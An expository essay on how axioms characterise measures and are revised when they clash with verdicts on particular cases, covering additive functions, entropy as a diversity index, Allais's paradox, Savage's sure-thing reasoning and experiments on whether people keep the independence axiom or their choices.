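# When a Measure's Axioms Were Revised Because of Their Verdicts on Particular Cases

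## How axioms fix a measure and how a single case can contradict them

A measure assigns numbers to things so that people can compare them, such as how diverse a forest is or how much a gamble is worth to the person holding it. One way to choose a measure is to collect examples, have people score them, and look for a formula that reproduces the scores. The other is to start instead from general conditions, called axioms, that an acceptable measure has to satisfy in every case. Sometimes a mathematician can then prove that exactly one measure, or one family of measures, satisfies all the axioms. This result is called a characterisation theorem. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, describes the ideal as a proof that anyone who wants a measure with certain properties has only these particular measures to choose from.

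Part of the appeal of axioms is that they can persuade people to accept a formula. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019), in *What are axiomatizations good for?*, point out that if you tell people to maximise a "utility function", many will suspect you of knowing too much mathematics and too little about human beings. But most will agree that they want to be able to compare any two options, and to prefer A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C. For a finite set of options, a theorem shows that these two modest conditions are equivalent to maximising a function. Anyone who accepts the conditions is therefore committed to the formula and to every answer it yields, including answers for cases nobody has thought about yet.

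People sometimes consider a particular case and disagree with the answer that a measure's axioms give. A case verdict is a judgment about one particular case that someone makes without deriving it from the axioms, and such verdicts have raised problems for some famous axioms. The French economist Maurice Allais devised gambles in which many people's choices break the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Game theorists objected to additivity, one of the axioms behind Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing the gains of cooperation. Researchers who used the rule to score the inputs of predictive models later objected to the axiom too. Some theorists of entropy replaced Claude Shannon's grouping axiom and got different entropies. In infinite populations, the principle that it is better if someone gains and no one loses conflicts with a strong form of impartiality between people.

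If people give up axioms once they see the consequences, perhaps they were judging the measure by particular cases all along. The axioms would then be only a convenient summary of those judgments, good until somebody found a case that didn't fit.

### A toy characterisation

The smallest useful example needs nothing beyond addition. Let f assign a number to each positive whole number, and impose a single axiom: for all m and n,

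f(m + n) = f(m) + f(n).

f(2) = f(1 + 1) = f(1) + f(1) = 2 × f(1). Likewise, f(3) = f(2 + 1) = f(2) + f(1) = 3 × f(1). Suppose that f(k) = k × f(1) for some number k. Then f(k + 1) = f(k) + f(1) = (k + 1) × f(1). The formula is true for 1, and whenever it is true for one number it is true for the next, so f(n) = n × f(1) for every n.

That shows that nothing else can satisfy the axiom. It remains to check that these functions do satisfy it, and they do: if f(n) = c × n for some constant c, then c × (m + n) = c × m + c × n. The axiom therefore characterises a family of functions, one for each c. Fix a unit, say f(1) = 3, and one function is left. It gives f(1,000) = 3,000, though nobody ever scored 1,000. (Strictly speaking, the unit is itself one scored example. It does little more than the choice between metres and feet does, apart from settling whether the numbers go up or down.)

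Axioms that look almost alike can differ greatly in how much they settle, and it takes a proof to find out. Changing one sign in the axiom, so that f(m × n) = f(m) + f(n), leaves many more functions possible. It follows that f(1) = 0 and that f(12) = f(2) + f(2) + f(3), but Leinster notes that the values at the prime numbers can be chosen freely. You can set f(2) = 1 and f(3) = 100, in which case f(4) is 2. Paul Erdős proved that if f also never decreases as n grows, it must be a constant times the logarithm of n. Even the first axiom settles less once f has to cover all real numbers. It still fixes the value at every fraction, but extending the formula to the other real numbers takes an extra condition, such as continuity.

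### When a case goes the other way

Suppose a cook defines f(n) as the number of points by which n pinches of salt improve a pot of soup, and assumes that every pinch adds 3 points. Then f(40) = 120. But when the cook adds forty pinches, the soup is worse than it was with no salt, so f(40) should be negative.

The result of 120 follows from the axiom, the unit, and the easily overlooked premise that forty pinches in one pot is the kind of thing the number 40 was meant to stand for. If 120 is wrong, at least one of these three premises is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

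Gärdenfors, in *Belief Revision*, illustrates this with a database that holds four beliefs: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. Giving up any one of the four beliefs would restore consistency, and logic alone does not determine which one to give up. Someone who gives up the claim about European swans may still want to keep part of it, and could weaken it to "all except this one" or "all except some of the Swedish ones".

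People can resolve a conflict between an axiom and the verdict on a particular case in four ways. They can correct the verdict, weaken or replace the axiom, limit the axiom's domain, or redescribe the case.

Correcting the verdict means keeping the axiom and changing one's mind about the case. Philosophers call this biting the bullet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* mentions. It would be silly in the soup example, but it isn't always. If the earth moves round the sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift against the farther ones over the year, and for almost three centuries after Copernicus nobody could see this happen. Astronomers kept the theory anyway, and in 1838 better instruments showed the shift, which had been too small to see before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* compares this with the orbit of Mercury, where astronomers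 also kept Newton's mechanics through decades of trouble, but the theory eventually proved wrong. So a single contrary case is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison with astronomy is only partly reassuring, though, because no better instrument can be built to check a verdict about which of two gambles is preferable.

Weakening the axiom means replacing it with a less demanding condition. The cook might require only that f(m + n) is no greater than f(m) + f(n), so that pinches can be worth less together than separately. With f(1) = 3, the weaker axiom still allows f(n) = 3n, but it also allows f(n) = 4n − n² and an f that is 3 for every n. These give two pinches a value of 6, 4 and 3 respectively, and only 4n − n² makes forty pinches a mistake, with a value of −1,440. The weaker axiom therefore permits the right verdict without implying it, and no characterisation theorem picks out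 a single measure any longer. The cook has to find another axiom or go back to judging amounts by taste.

The cook could instead keep the original equation but limit its domain to totals of up to four pinches. Then f(2), f(3) and f(4) are 6, 9 and 12, and the axiom does not apply to forty. This is respectable only if there is a reason to draw the line at four. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a theorist who restricts a well-known axiom about gambles to those whose prizes are prime numbers of dollars. The restricted axiom is logically weaker, so it should be easier to believe, but everyone would trust it less. Readers would infer that the theorist had found counterexamples, and would see no reason why restricting prizes to primes should rule out other counterexamples. Gilboa and colleagues contrast this with excluding gambles that involve probabilities below one in ten because people have trouble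 understanding small probabilities. That reason at least explains why the axiom should fail for those gambles.

Redescription keeps the axiom but changes what it applies to. If f(n) is the improvement from n pinches *each in its own pot*, then forty pinches in forty pots are worth 120, and the axiom doesn't apply to forty pinches in one pot.

Economists sometimes defend an axiom against a counterexample by redescribing the options. Amartya Sen described a polite guest who always takes the second-largest apple. Offered apples of 200, 180 and 160 grams, she takes the 180-gram one. If the 200-gram apple is removed, she takes the 160-gram one instead, although the 180-gram one is still available. This violates the axiom that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice. Gilboa and colleagues reply that taking the 180-gram apple and leaving a bigger one for somebody else is a different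 option from greedily taking the biggest apple. Once the description includes her social standing, her preferences are consistent. Leonard Savage gave a similar reply when Robert Aumann objected that people's ranking of a swimsuit and an umbrella depends on the weather, which Savage's axioms do not allow. Savage answered that the outcome is lying by the pool on a sunny day, not the swimsuit itself.

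Redescribing a case finely enough can rescue almost any axiom from it, but an axiom that no case could contradict rules nothing out. Savage seems to have felt this worry, since he made fun of his own defence by writing that he would not mind being hanged so long as he came out of it in good health. Fine descriptions are also hard to apply in practice. An economist with only supermarket scanner records can see who bought an umbrella but not what it was like to carry it.

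Only weakening, replacing or limiting an axiom counts as a revision here, since the other two responses change neither its wording nor its scope. It is not always clear whether a response counts as a revision. Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces is that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, names several responses to such cases, among them "surrender" (rejecting the conjecture), "monster-barring" (rejecting the counterexample) and "exception-barring" (improving the conjecture by excluding cases). A mathematician who insists that the hollow cube is not a proper polyhedron and one who restricts the formula to polyhedra without hollows end up with much the same theorem, but they disagree about whether the formula ever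 had an exception.

### Losing an axiom and losing a measure

Rejecting an axiom does not always mean rejecting the measure built on it. Suppose the toy example also had the axiom f(2n) = 2 × f(n). This follows from the addition axiom, so removing it would still leave f(n) = 3n. This is one reason why Thomson (2001), in *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory*, discusses whether the axioms in a characterisation are logically independent. The usual test is to look, for each axiom, for a measure that violates it but satisfies all the others. The function 3n² has the right unit but violates the addition axiom, while 5n satisfies the addition axiom but has the wrong unit, so those two conditions are independent. The doubling axiom fails the test because every function that satisfies the addition axiom also satisfies the doubling axiom.

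Dmitry Faddeev characterised Shannon entropy, the standard measure of the uncertainty in a list of probabilities, with axioms that included symmetry, the condition that the order of the probabilities makes no difference. Leinster proves the result without assuming symmetry, by stating one of the other axioms in a more general form. Symmetry still follows from his axioms, so declining to assume it doesn't allow a different measure. Dropping an axiom resolves a conflict with a case only if the remaining axioms allow a measure that agrees with the verdict on that case.

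A measure can also prove unsuitable for a particular use while still satisfying all its axioms. Ecologists often use Shannon entropy as an index of biological diversity, and for equally common species it equals the logarithm of the number of species. Leinster, adapting examples from the botanist Lou Jost, imagines a plague that wipes out 900,000 of a continent's million equally common species. In base ten, the logarithm falls from 6 to 5, so the index drops by 17%. It drops by more, 21%, when a community of four equally common species loses one of them.

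In a second example, an oil company wants to destroy all the wildlife on 8 of 16 equal islands. The islands have no species in common, and each has the diversity of four equally common species. The entropy of the whole group is log 64, and the entropy of either half is log 32, which is five sixths as much. In court, the company can argue that 83% of the diversity will survive, and its opponents can use the same index to argue that 83% will be destroyed.

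The remedy in both examples is to use the exponential of entropy, which converts entropy into an equivalent number of equally common species. This number falls by 90% in the plague, by 25% in the community of four, and by 50% on the islands. The examples don't refute any axiom in Faddeev's theorem, and people who work on codes still use entropy itself because they need the logarithm to measure how many binary digits a message takes. But the examples revealed a condition that entropy does not meet and that anyone reasoning about percentages of diversity would want. If several equally large islands have the same pattern of abundances but no species in common, the diversity of the group should be that of one island multiplied by the number of islands. Ecologists call this the replication principle. It is a general axiom, but the two examples are the most convincing argument for it.

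That seems to support the view that we judge axioms by cases, but the philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that rules and cases correct each other. In a passage quoted in Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he held that we amend a rule of inference when it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference when it violates a rule we are unwilling to amend. He admitted that this was circular but considered the circle a virtuous one. John Rawls, who brought the method into moral philosophy, held that people have considered judgments at every level of generality, from particular situations to abstract conditions on a whole moral view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. This makes the question harder, because an axiom might then be a judgment in its own right, held as firmly as any verdict about a case, rather than a summary of verdicts.

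Gärdenfors mentions the idea that people who have to give something up give up whichever of their beliefs is least entrenched. If so, an axiom that conflicts with a case may be revised because it was weakly held, while a more entrenched axiom may be kept. One revision is therefore not enough to show that verdicts on cases take priority over axioms. That also depends on how often people who see the conflict keep the axiom and change the verdict, and on whether they had any reason to believe the axiom apart from the cases it got right.

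## The independence axiom and Allais's gambles

In 1952 Leonard Savage, an American statistician, made two hypothetical choices that contradicted an axiom of his own theory. When he saw the conflict, he kept the axiom and changed one of the choices. The axiom was closely related to independence, the part of expected utility theory that critics attack most often.

### What independence requires

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as 100 million francs with probability 0.11 and nothing with probability 0.89. Expected utility theory ranks lotteries by giving each outcome x a number u(x), its utility. If lottery p gives the outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

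U(p) = p₁ × u(x₁) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ).

A person obeys the theory if there is some function u for which she likes p at least as much as q exactly when U(p) is at least as large as U(q). The function u can differ from person to person and need not be proportional to money, so she can obey the theory and still prefer a certain 100 million to an even chance of 250 million.

The independence axiom is about mixtures. Write αp + (1 − α)r for the lottery that gives her lottery p with probability α and lottery r otherwise. The axiom is that for all lotteries p, q and r, and every α strictly between 0 and 1,

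p is at least as good as q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r.

*The Allais paradox* (Mongin 2019) gives a characterisation theorem that combines independence with two other axioms. The first is that an agent can compare any two lotteries and does so transitively, and the second is continuity, which roughly means that her preferences don't jump when probabilities change very slightly. Her preferences satisfy all three axioms if and only if she ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also what distinguish the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

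The proof uses independence to replace an outcome in a lottery with a gamble that is equally good. Suppose the best outcome is 500 million, with utility 1, and the worst is nothing, with utility 0. By continuity, some chance of 500 million, say 0.95, is exactly as good to an agent as a certain 100 million, so u(100) = 0.95. Independence ensures that she can replace 100 million in any lottery with a 0.95 chance of 500 million without making the lottery better or worse. After these replacements, every lottery is an overall chance of 500 million, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

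Many people find the American economist Paul Samuelson's argument for the axiom hard to resist. Suppose you prefer p to q. You pick one of them, and then a coin toss decides whether you get your pick or r. If you get r, your pick made no difference. If you get your pick, you would rather it were p. So you should pick p before the toss.

Preferences between ordinary goods need not satisfy a condition like independence. Whether you would rather have a left shoe or a glove may depend on whether you already own the right shoe, because you can wear both shoes at once. But you never receive both p and r, so it is hard to see how r could make p more or less worth having.

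### An axiom that its first users left out

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did not list independence among their axioms for expected utility in the 1947 edition of their book on game theory. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, explain how the proof worked without listing it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied their axioms to classes of lotteries, each containing all the lotteries that a person finds equally good, rather than to individual lotteries. But you can mix two classes only if it makes no difference which lottery you take from each. This requirement is a form of independence, because it means that if P and P′ are equally good, mixing each of them with Q in the same proportion must give equally good results.

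Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this to adding masses. The combined mass of two objects stays the same if you replace one with another of equal mass, as physicists know from experiment. As Fishburn and Wakker point out, nobody had established the corresponding fact about lotteries. Norman Dalkey noticed the hidden assumption in 1949, but few people read his paper. Jacob Marschak and John Nash each stated the independence axiom explicitly in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*, and in 1952 Edmond Malinvaud became the first to publish an explanation of how the 1947 axioms had assumed it. So for a few years readers could accept those axioms without realising that they were accepting independence.

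According to Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, Samuelson wrote three papers attacking von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms between mid-April and early May 1950, but by 1952 he resolutely supported them. Savage had persuaded him by letter that a rational person should accept the independence axiom. In the same correspondence, Samuelson convinced Savage that expected utility needs the axiom at full strength, not just the weaker conditions in a 1948 paper by Savage and Milton Friedman.

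Accounts differ on which argument persuaded Samuelson. Fishburn and Wakker report that Savage first used an argument about bookmaking, and that Samuelson later found a better reason by "brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'". The blog post *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), which draws on Moscati, credits one sentence in a letter from Savage. Savage wrote roughly that any sane person will prefer one action to another if its consequence is not worse in any possible event and is better in at least one.

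How much that sentence proves depends on what counts as a consequence. If consequences are sums of money, almost everyone would accept it, but independence doesn't follow. If a consequence can itself be a lottery, independence does follow, because αp + (1 − α)r and αq + (1 − α)r both give r in one event, and in the other the first gives p and the second gives q. All the reasons on record are general, and Samuelson does not seem to have changed his mind by checking the axiom against a list of gambles.

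### Two choices that no utility function fits

Allais proposed the following pair of choices. Amounts are in millions of francs.

| | Gamble | Prizes and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Gamble 1 | 100 for certain |
| | Gamble 2 | 500 with 0.10; 100 with 0.89; 0 with 0.01 |
| Second choice | Gamble 3 | 100 with 0.11; 0 with 0.89 |
| | Gamble 4 | 500 with 0.10; 0 with 0.90 |

Allais thought that a very prudent person would take Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. Gamble 2 is worth more on average, 139 million against 100 million, but it could leave you with nothing, while Gamble 1 makes you rich for certain. In the second choice, you will probably win nothing whichever gamble you take. The chances of winning are almost the same, and Gamble 4's prize is five times as large.

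Suppose someone with the utility function u makes these choices. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100) + 0.01 × u(0).

Subtract 0.89 × u(100) from both sides:

0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that

0.10 × u(500) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(100) + 0.89 × u(0).

Subtract 0.89 × u(0) from both sides:

0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(100).

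The second and fourth lines contradict each other for every u. Caution doesn't remove the contradiction, because u already allows for it. With u(0) = 0 and u(500) = 1, the first choice requires u(100) to be more than 10/11, or about 0.91, and the second requires it to be less. The person from the proof, with u(100) = 0.95, should take Gamble 1 and then Gamble 3.

So far the choices contradict expected utility theory as a whole. To pin the blame on independence, Mongin rewrites the gambles using an extra lottery, L, which pays 500 with probability 10/11 and 0 with probability 1/11. A 0.11 chance of playing L is a 0.10 chance of 500 and a 0.01 chance of nothing. The four gambles then become:

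- Gamble 1: 100 with probability 0.11, and 100 with probability 0.89.
- Gamble 2: L with probability 0.11, and 100 with probability 0.89.
- Gamble 3: 100 with probability 0.11, and 0 with probability 0.89.
- Gamble 4: L with probability 0.11, and 0 with probability 0.89.

Each choice is now between 100 and L with probability 0.11, and the two choices differ only in what happens the other 89% of the time. By independence, that difference shouldn't matter, so anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must prefer 100 to L, and anyone who prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 must prefer L to 100.

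The rewriting also relies on an assumption that economists call reduction. Under reduction, a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries is exactly as good as the one-stage lottery you get by multiplying out the probabilities. Allais's Gamble 4 has one stage but the rewritten version has two, so someone who cares about the difference could choose Gambles 1 and 4 without violating independence. This is easy to miss because the usual mathematics treats the two versions as the same object. Mongin says that most decision theorists have nonetheless blamed independence, and that their most influential reason may be that alternative theories are easier to build if you keep reduction.

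### The Paris conference

The choices became famous because of a conference on risk that France's national research centre held in Paris from 12 to 17 May 1952. Savage and Samuelson were the main defenders of expected utility there, and Allais led a small group of French critics. The two choices don't appear in the proceedings. Allais put a problem of this kind to Savage privately, over lunch by the usual account, and Savage's answers violated his own theory. Allais published the gambles the following year.

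Allais said that the only issue was whether a rational man should follow expected utility theory. Textbooks usually present his gambles as evidence that real people don't maximise expected utility, but Mongin shows from the conference proceedings that this can't have been the point, since almost everyone there had already conceded it. Samuelson called the theory "rather insignificant" as an account of how real men behave, and only Friedman made a sustained attempt to defend it as a description.

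He answered that a rational person has to rank options consistently, use objective probabilities where they exist, and respect dominance. Respecting dominance means never choosing a lottery when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level and a better chance of reaching some level. These conditions don't imply expected utility, and choosing Gambles 1 and 4 satisfies all of them. Neither Gamble 1 nor Gamble 2 dominates the other, because Gamble 1 has the better chance of at least 100 million and Gamble 2 has the better chance of 500 million. Neither Gamble 3 nor Gamble 4 dominates the other, for the same reason.

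That wouldn't persuade anyone who thought independence also belonged on the list. So Allais also proposed what he called an experimental definition of rationality, which was to observe what people whom everybody considers rational choose. Morlat, another of the French critics, had used a similar argument at the conference. In his first choice, one gamble carries a 1% risk of the guillotine, a 49% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of 2,000. The other carries a 2% risk of the guillotine, a 48% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of a million. For his second choice, Morlat moved 48 percentage points from the 1,000-franc prize to the guillotine in both gambles, raising the risks of death to 49% and 50%. He reported that many reasonable men took the safer gamble in the first choice and the chance of a million in the second. This pattern also violates independence, since both gambles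 were changed in the same way.

Allais also had a reply to Samuelson's argument about the coin. Samuelson asked what you would want after the coin had landed, when r is no longer possible, but you have to choose before it lands, when r could still happen. You will receive only one of the prizes, but you face all of the risks together when you choose. If the other 89% also pays 100 million, an 11% chance of 100 million makes the prize certain. If the other 89% pays nothing, you will probably win nothing.

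This is a good reply to the claim that independence is part of the meaning of rationality. It gives less support to the claim that choosing Gambles 1 and 4 is *more* rational than obeying the axiom, which Allais also seems to have wanted to establish. Mongin thinks Allais could do so only by moving from the rationality of choices to the rationality of people. On Mongin's reading, which he admits goes beyond what Allais stated, Allais's rational man follows general rules that he is prepared to answer for, and one of these may be to take a guaranteed fortune when offered one. If that is right, the dispute was partly between two rules, not just between a rule and an intuition about a case.

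### Savage's hundred tickets

Savage gave his own account in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where the prizes are $500,000 and $2,500,000. He admitted that he had at first preferred Gambles 1 and 4 and still felt drawn to both. But he thought that anyone who has tentatively accepted a theory of rational choice must carefully examine the cases where it seems to go wrong, and decide in each case whether to trust the theory or the first impression.

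The axiom he had violated was not quite independence. Savage's theory doesn't start from probabilities. It starts from acts, which give a result for each way the world might turn out. His sure-thing principle is that if two acts give the same result in some event, the choice between them should not depend on what that result is. Fishburn and Wakker illustrate it with bets on a three-horse race. If two bets both pay $3 when the first horse wins, raising both payments to $4 should not change which bet you prefer. (Savage himself used the name for a looser idea. A businessman who would buy a property if the Republican won the election, and would also buy it if the Democrat won, should buy it without waiting for the result. He called the formal axiom P2.)

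To apply this principle to Allais's gambles, Savage imagined a draw from a hundred numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In each choice, both gambles pay the same if one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, so Savage looked only at tickets 1 to 11. On those tickets, Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 is identical to Gamble 2, so both choices depend on whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he would not, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and wrote that he had corrected an error.

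Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, take this apart using the work of the philosopher John Broome. Broome noticed that believing a principle to be a requirement of rationality doesn't give you a way to reason yourself into satisfying it. You can believe that your preferences ought to be consistent and still be stuck with the ones you have. Dietrich and colleagues divide what Savage did into four stages:

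1. He brings along his original preferences, for Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3.
2. Looking at the tickets, he finds that he prefers Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 on the assumption that one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, and that he is indifferent on the assumption that one of the others does. He doesn't reason his way to the first of these attitudes. He just consults his taste.
3. He reasons: assuming tickets 1 to 11, rather Gamble 3; assuming the others, either will do; tickets 1 to 11 might come up; so, rather Gamble 3.
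4. He now prefers Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 and also Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. One of the two preferences has to go, and the older one fades.

Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Broome's objection doesn't apply to Savage. Savage reaches his new preference by using a rule of inference that seems right to him. He never argues that rationality requires P2 and that he must therefore prefer Gamble 3. No rule of inference removes his old preference, which goes away by itself if it goes away at all.

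### Was it an error?

Savage's word "error" suggests that something went wrong when he first chose Gamble 4, but it is hard to say what. Dietrich and colleagues rule out several explanations. Savage hadn't reasoned at all, so he couldn't have reasoned badly. He hadn't given in to temptation against his better judgment. He hadn't misread the gambles, since Allais's version states every prize and probability. He had failed to notice how he would choose if he thought only about tickets 1 to 11, but that oversight didn't cause his preference for Gamble 4.

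The ticket version changed the comparison Savage was making. In Allais's version, you compare a 90% chance of nothing with an 89% chance, and the difference looks trivial, whereas in the ticket version you compare one losing ticket with none. Savage gave the analogy of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio and pay $2,228.41, until he reflects that if he already had the car he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. Savage assumed, without saying why, that the second way of looking at the radio is the right one, and he made the same unexplained assumption about the tickets. Someone could just as well say that crossing out 89 tickets makes ticket 1 look more important than it is.

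The economist Ole Hagen also pointed out a problem with the table itself in 1972. Allais specified only the probabilities, not which tickets win. Suppose that Gamble 4 pays out on tickets 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11. Its probabilities are unchanged, but Gambles 3 and 4 now agree only on tickets 12 to 90, so crossing out the shared results no longer makes the two choices identical. Mongin calls Savage's argument specious for this reason.

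That seems too harsh. Hagen's table does show that Savage needs another premise, that it doesn't matter *which* ten tickets win. Fishburn and Wakker prove that the sure-thing principle and independence are equivalent given this premise and some technical conditions. Without the premise, they show, the sure-thing principle is not enough for expected utility. But the premise is very modest, and Allais could hardly reject it, because he described his gambles by their probabilities alone. If the two versions of Gamble 4 are equally good and preferences are transitive, then anyone who prefers Hagen's version to Gamble 3 must also prefer Savage's version to Gamble 3, so the conflict returns. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987), a paper from Bell Labs, suggests that the whole debate can be refocused on these two assumptions, that preferences are transitive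 and that only the probabilities of the outcomes matter.

Stage 3 is the more serious difficulty. The rule Savage uses there is another form of the sure-thing principle, which is what Allais denied. Someone who prefers Gamble 1 *because* it is certain will see from the table that tickets 12 to 100 make it certain. Telling this person to ignore those tickets is asking them to accept the axiom. So the table can't prove to a follower of Allais that choosing Gamble 4 was a mistake.

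But it puts the axiom in the form people are most likely to find obvious, and it raises a case that Allais's version never does, the choice on tickets 1 to 11 alone. The axiom showed only that Savage's two choices were inconsistent, and he needed his verdict on this new case to decide which one to change. If he had preferred the ten-to-one chance, the same reasoning would have led him to keep Gamble 4 and give up Gamble 1.

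Savage used a new description of the gambles to persuade himself to change one of his choices. He could instead have used one to defend his original choices, as economists did for the polite guest and her apples. If he had treated ending up with nothing after turning down a certain $500,000 as worse than simply ending up with nothing, Gambles 2 and 4 would have had different outcomes and the contradiction would have disappeared.

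Dietrich and colleagues think Savage trusted the preference he formed while looking at the tickets because he approved of looking at gambles that way. That is unsurprising because he had built his theory out of acts and events. Another person could follow him through the first three stages, reach the same two contradictory preferences, and lose the new preference instead of the old one. Or she could drop her preference for Gamble 4 while looking at the tickets and regain it as soon as she returned to Allais's version.

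## Experiments on whether people keep the axiom or the choice

Savage kept his axiom and gave up his first choice, but he was defending his own theory. Since the 1960s, experimenters have shown the same conflict to people with no theory to defend, to see whether they give up the axiom or the choice. The experimenters still disagree about the result, largely because small changes in how they ask the question change the answer.

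### Arguing with the participants

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon published an early experiment with business executives. According to Mongin, the executives made a pair of choices like Allais's and then read two written answers that supposedly came from other participants, one defending the axiom and the other defending Allais's pattern of taking the certain prize in the first choice and the riskier gamble in the second. The executives said which answer they preferred and why. MacCrimmon repeated this twice with small variations and then interviewed them. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, report that the discussions lasted about half an hour and covered five axioms, and that most choices agreed with the axioms from the start or by the end. Several later researchers suspected that MacCrimmon had unintentionally persuaded the executives to accept the axioms.

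In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation. Their 29 participants made hypothetical choices in a version of Allais's problem. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle then read an argument for obeying it, those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it, and everyone chose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. In a second experiment, which Benjamin and colleagues call puzzling, people read both arguments, made their choices and rated the arguments. Most obeyed the principle in Allais's problem but rated the argument against it as more compelling.

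Hypothetical choices by 29 people are limited evidence. But *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites two much larger experiments, from 2024 and 2025, in which violations also persisted after participants read the arguments. In the 2024 experiment, 147 participants played for real money. Before reading the arguments, 60 of them (41%) broke the sure-thing principle, about as many in Allais's direction as in the opposite one. Afterwards 61 broke it, 50 in Allais's direction and 11 in the other.

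The arguments therefore left the number of violations unchanged, but more of the violations followed Allais's pattern. This is partly because more people read Allais's argument. Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers. Of the 60 people who read it, 32 (53%) switched to obeying the axiom, while 31 of the 87 who read Allais's argument (36%) adopted his pattern. Half of the 32 people Savage persuaded had started with the pattern that nobody defends, taking the gamble in the first choice and the safer option in the second.

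This design gives every participant an argument against the choice they have just made. It measures how easily people change their choices in either direction, but participants are never asked whether they wanted to obey the axiom in the first place.

### Asking about the axiom first

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, the economists Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, general rules for choosing between lotteries. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, and participants did not know which lotteries they would be. For each rule, participants decided whether to have the rule applied for them or to make their own choices, and this decision could determine what they were paid. Six of the rules were standard axioms. One was independence, stated in terms of mixtures, and 83% of participants chose to have it applied.

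Participants then made 33 choices between actual lotteries, many of which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because earlier participants had broken axioms on them. Of the people who had selected the independence axiom, 75% broke it at least once. Across the six axioms, people who had selected an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't.

Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each conflict between a rule they had selected and the choices they had made. People could drop the rule, change their choices, do both, or do neither. There were 96 such conflicts involving the independence axiom. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 34% of them and dropped the axiom in 16%. In 47%, they kept both the axiom and the choices that violated it.

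Those who took a side therefore favoured the axiom, as Savage had, by about two to one. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as evidence that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. They suggest that the effort of changing an answer explains the 47%. Over all six axioms, people left 31% of conflicts alone the first time an axiom came up and 40% the last time. This fits their suggestion, but a difference of this size could easily be chance.

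People may also side with a rule simply because an experimenter has put it in front of them. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of independence is that if you prefer p to q, you must prefer the mixture containing q to the mixture containing p. Only 14% selected it in the laboratory. Nielsen and Rehbeck then repeated the independence part online with 500 people, of whom 75% selected independence and 25% selected its opposite. This is what people did when their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected:

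| Rule selected and then broken | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

Online, people gave up their choices for the opposite of independence exactly as often as for independence itself, so the 31% is hard to read as respect for the axiom. Some people who selected the opposite rule may have been confused, since those who scored badly on the comprehension questions selected it more often, but some of the people who deferred to independence may have been confused too. Participants who scored below average on a test made of puzzles with tempting wrong answers changed their choices to fit independence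 about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average split almost evenly (27% against 30%). If careful thought led people to independence, one would expect the higher scorers to favor it more.

### Taking the axioms one at a time

In the 2022 experiment's main result, which pooled all six axioms, people changed their choices in 47% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 13%. Bayle and colleagues object that pooling gave extra weight to people with many violations and to axioms with many questions. They reanalysed the data by giving each person a score for each axiom, the share of violations that the person corrected, and compared it with the same score for the opposite rule. A clear difference remained for only two axioms, transitivity and the one about removing unchosen options, which Sen's polite guest breaks. They found no reliable difference for independence,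 either in the laboratory or online.

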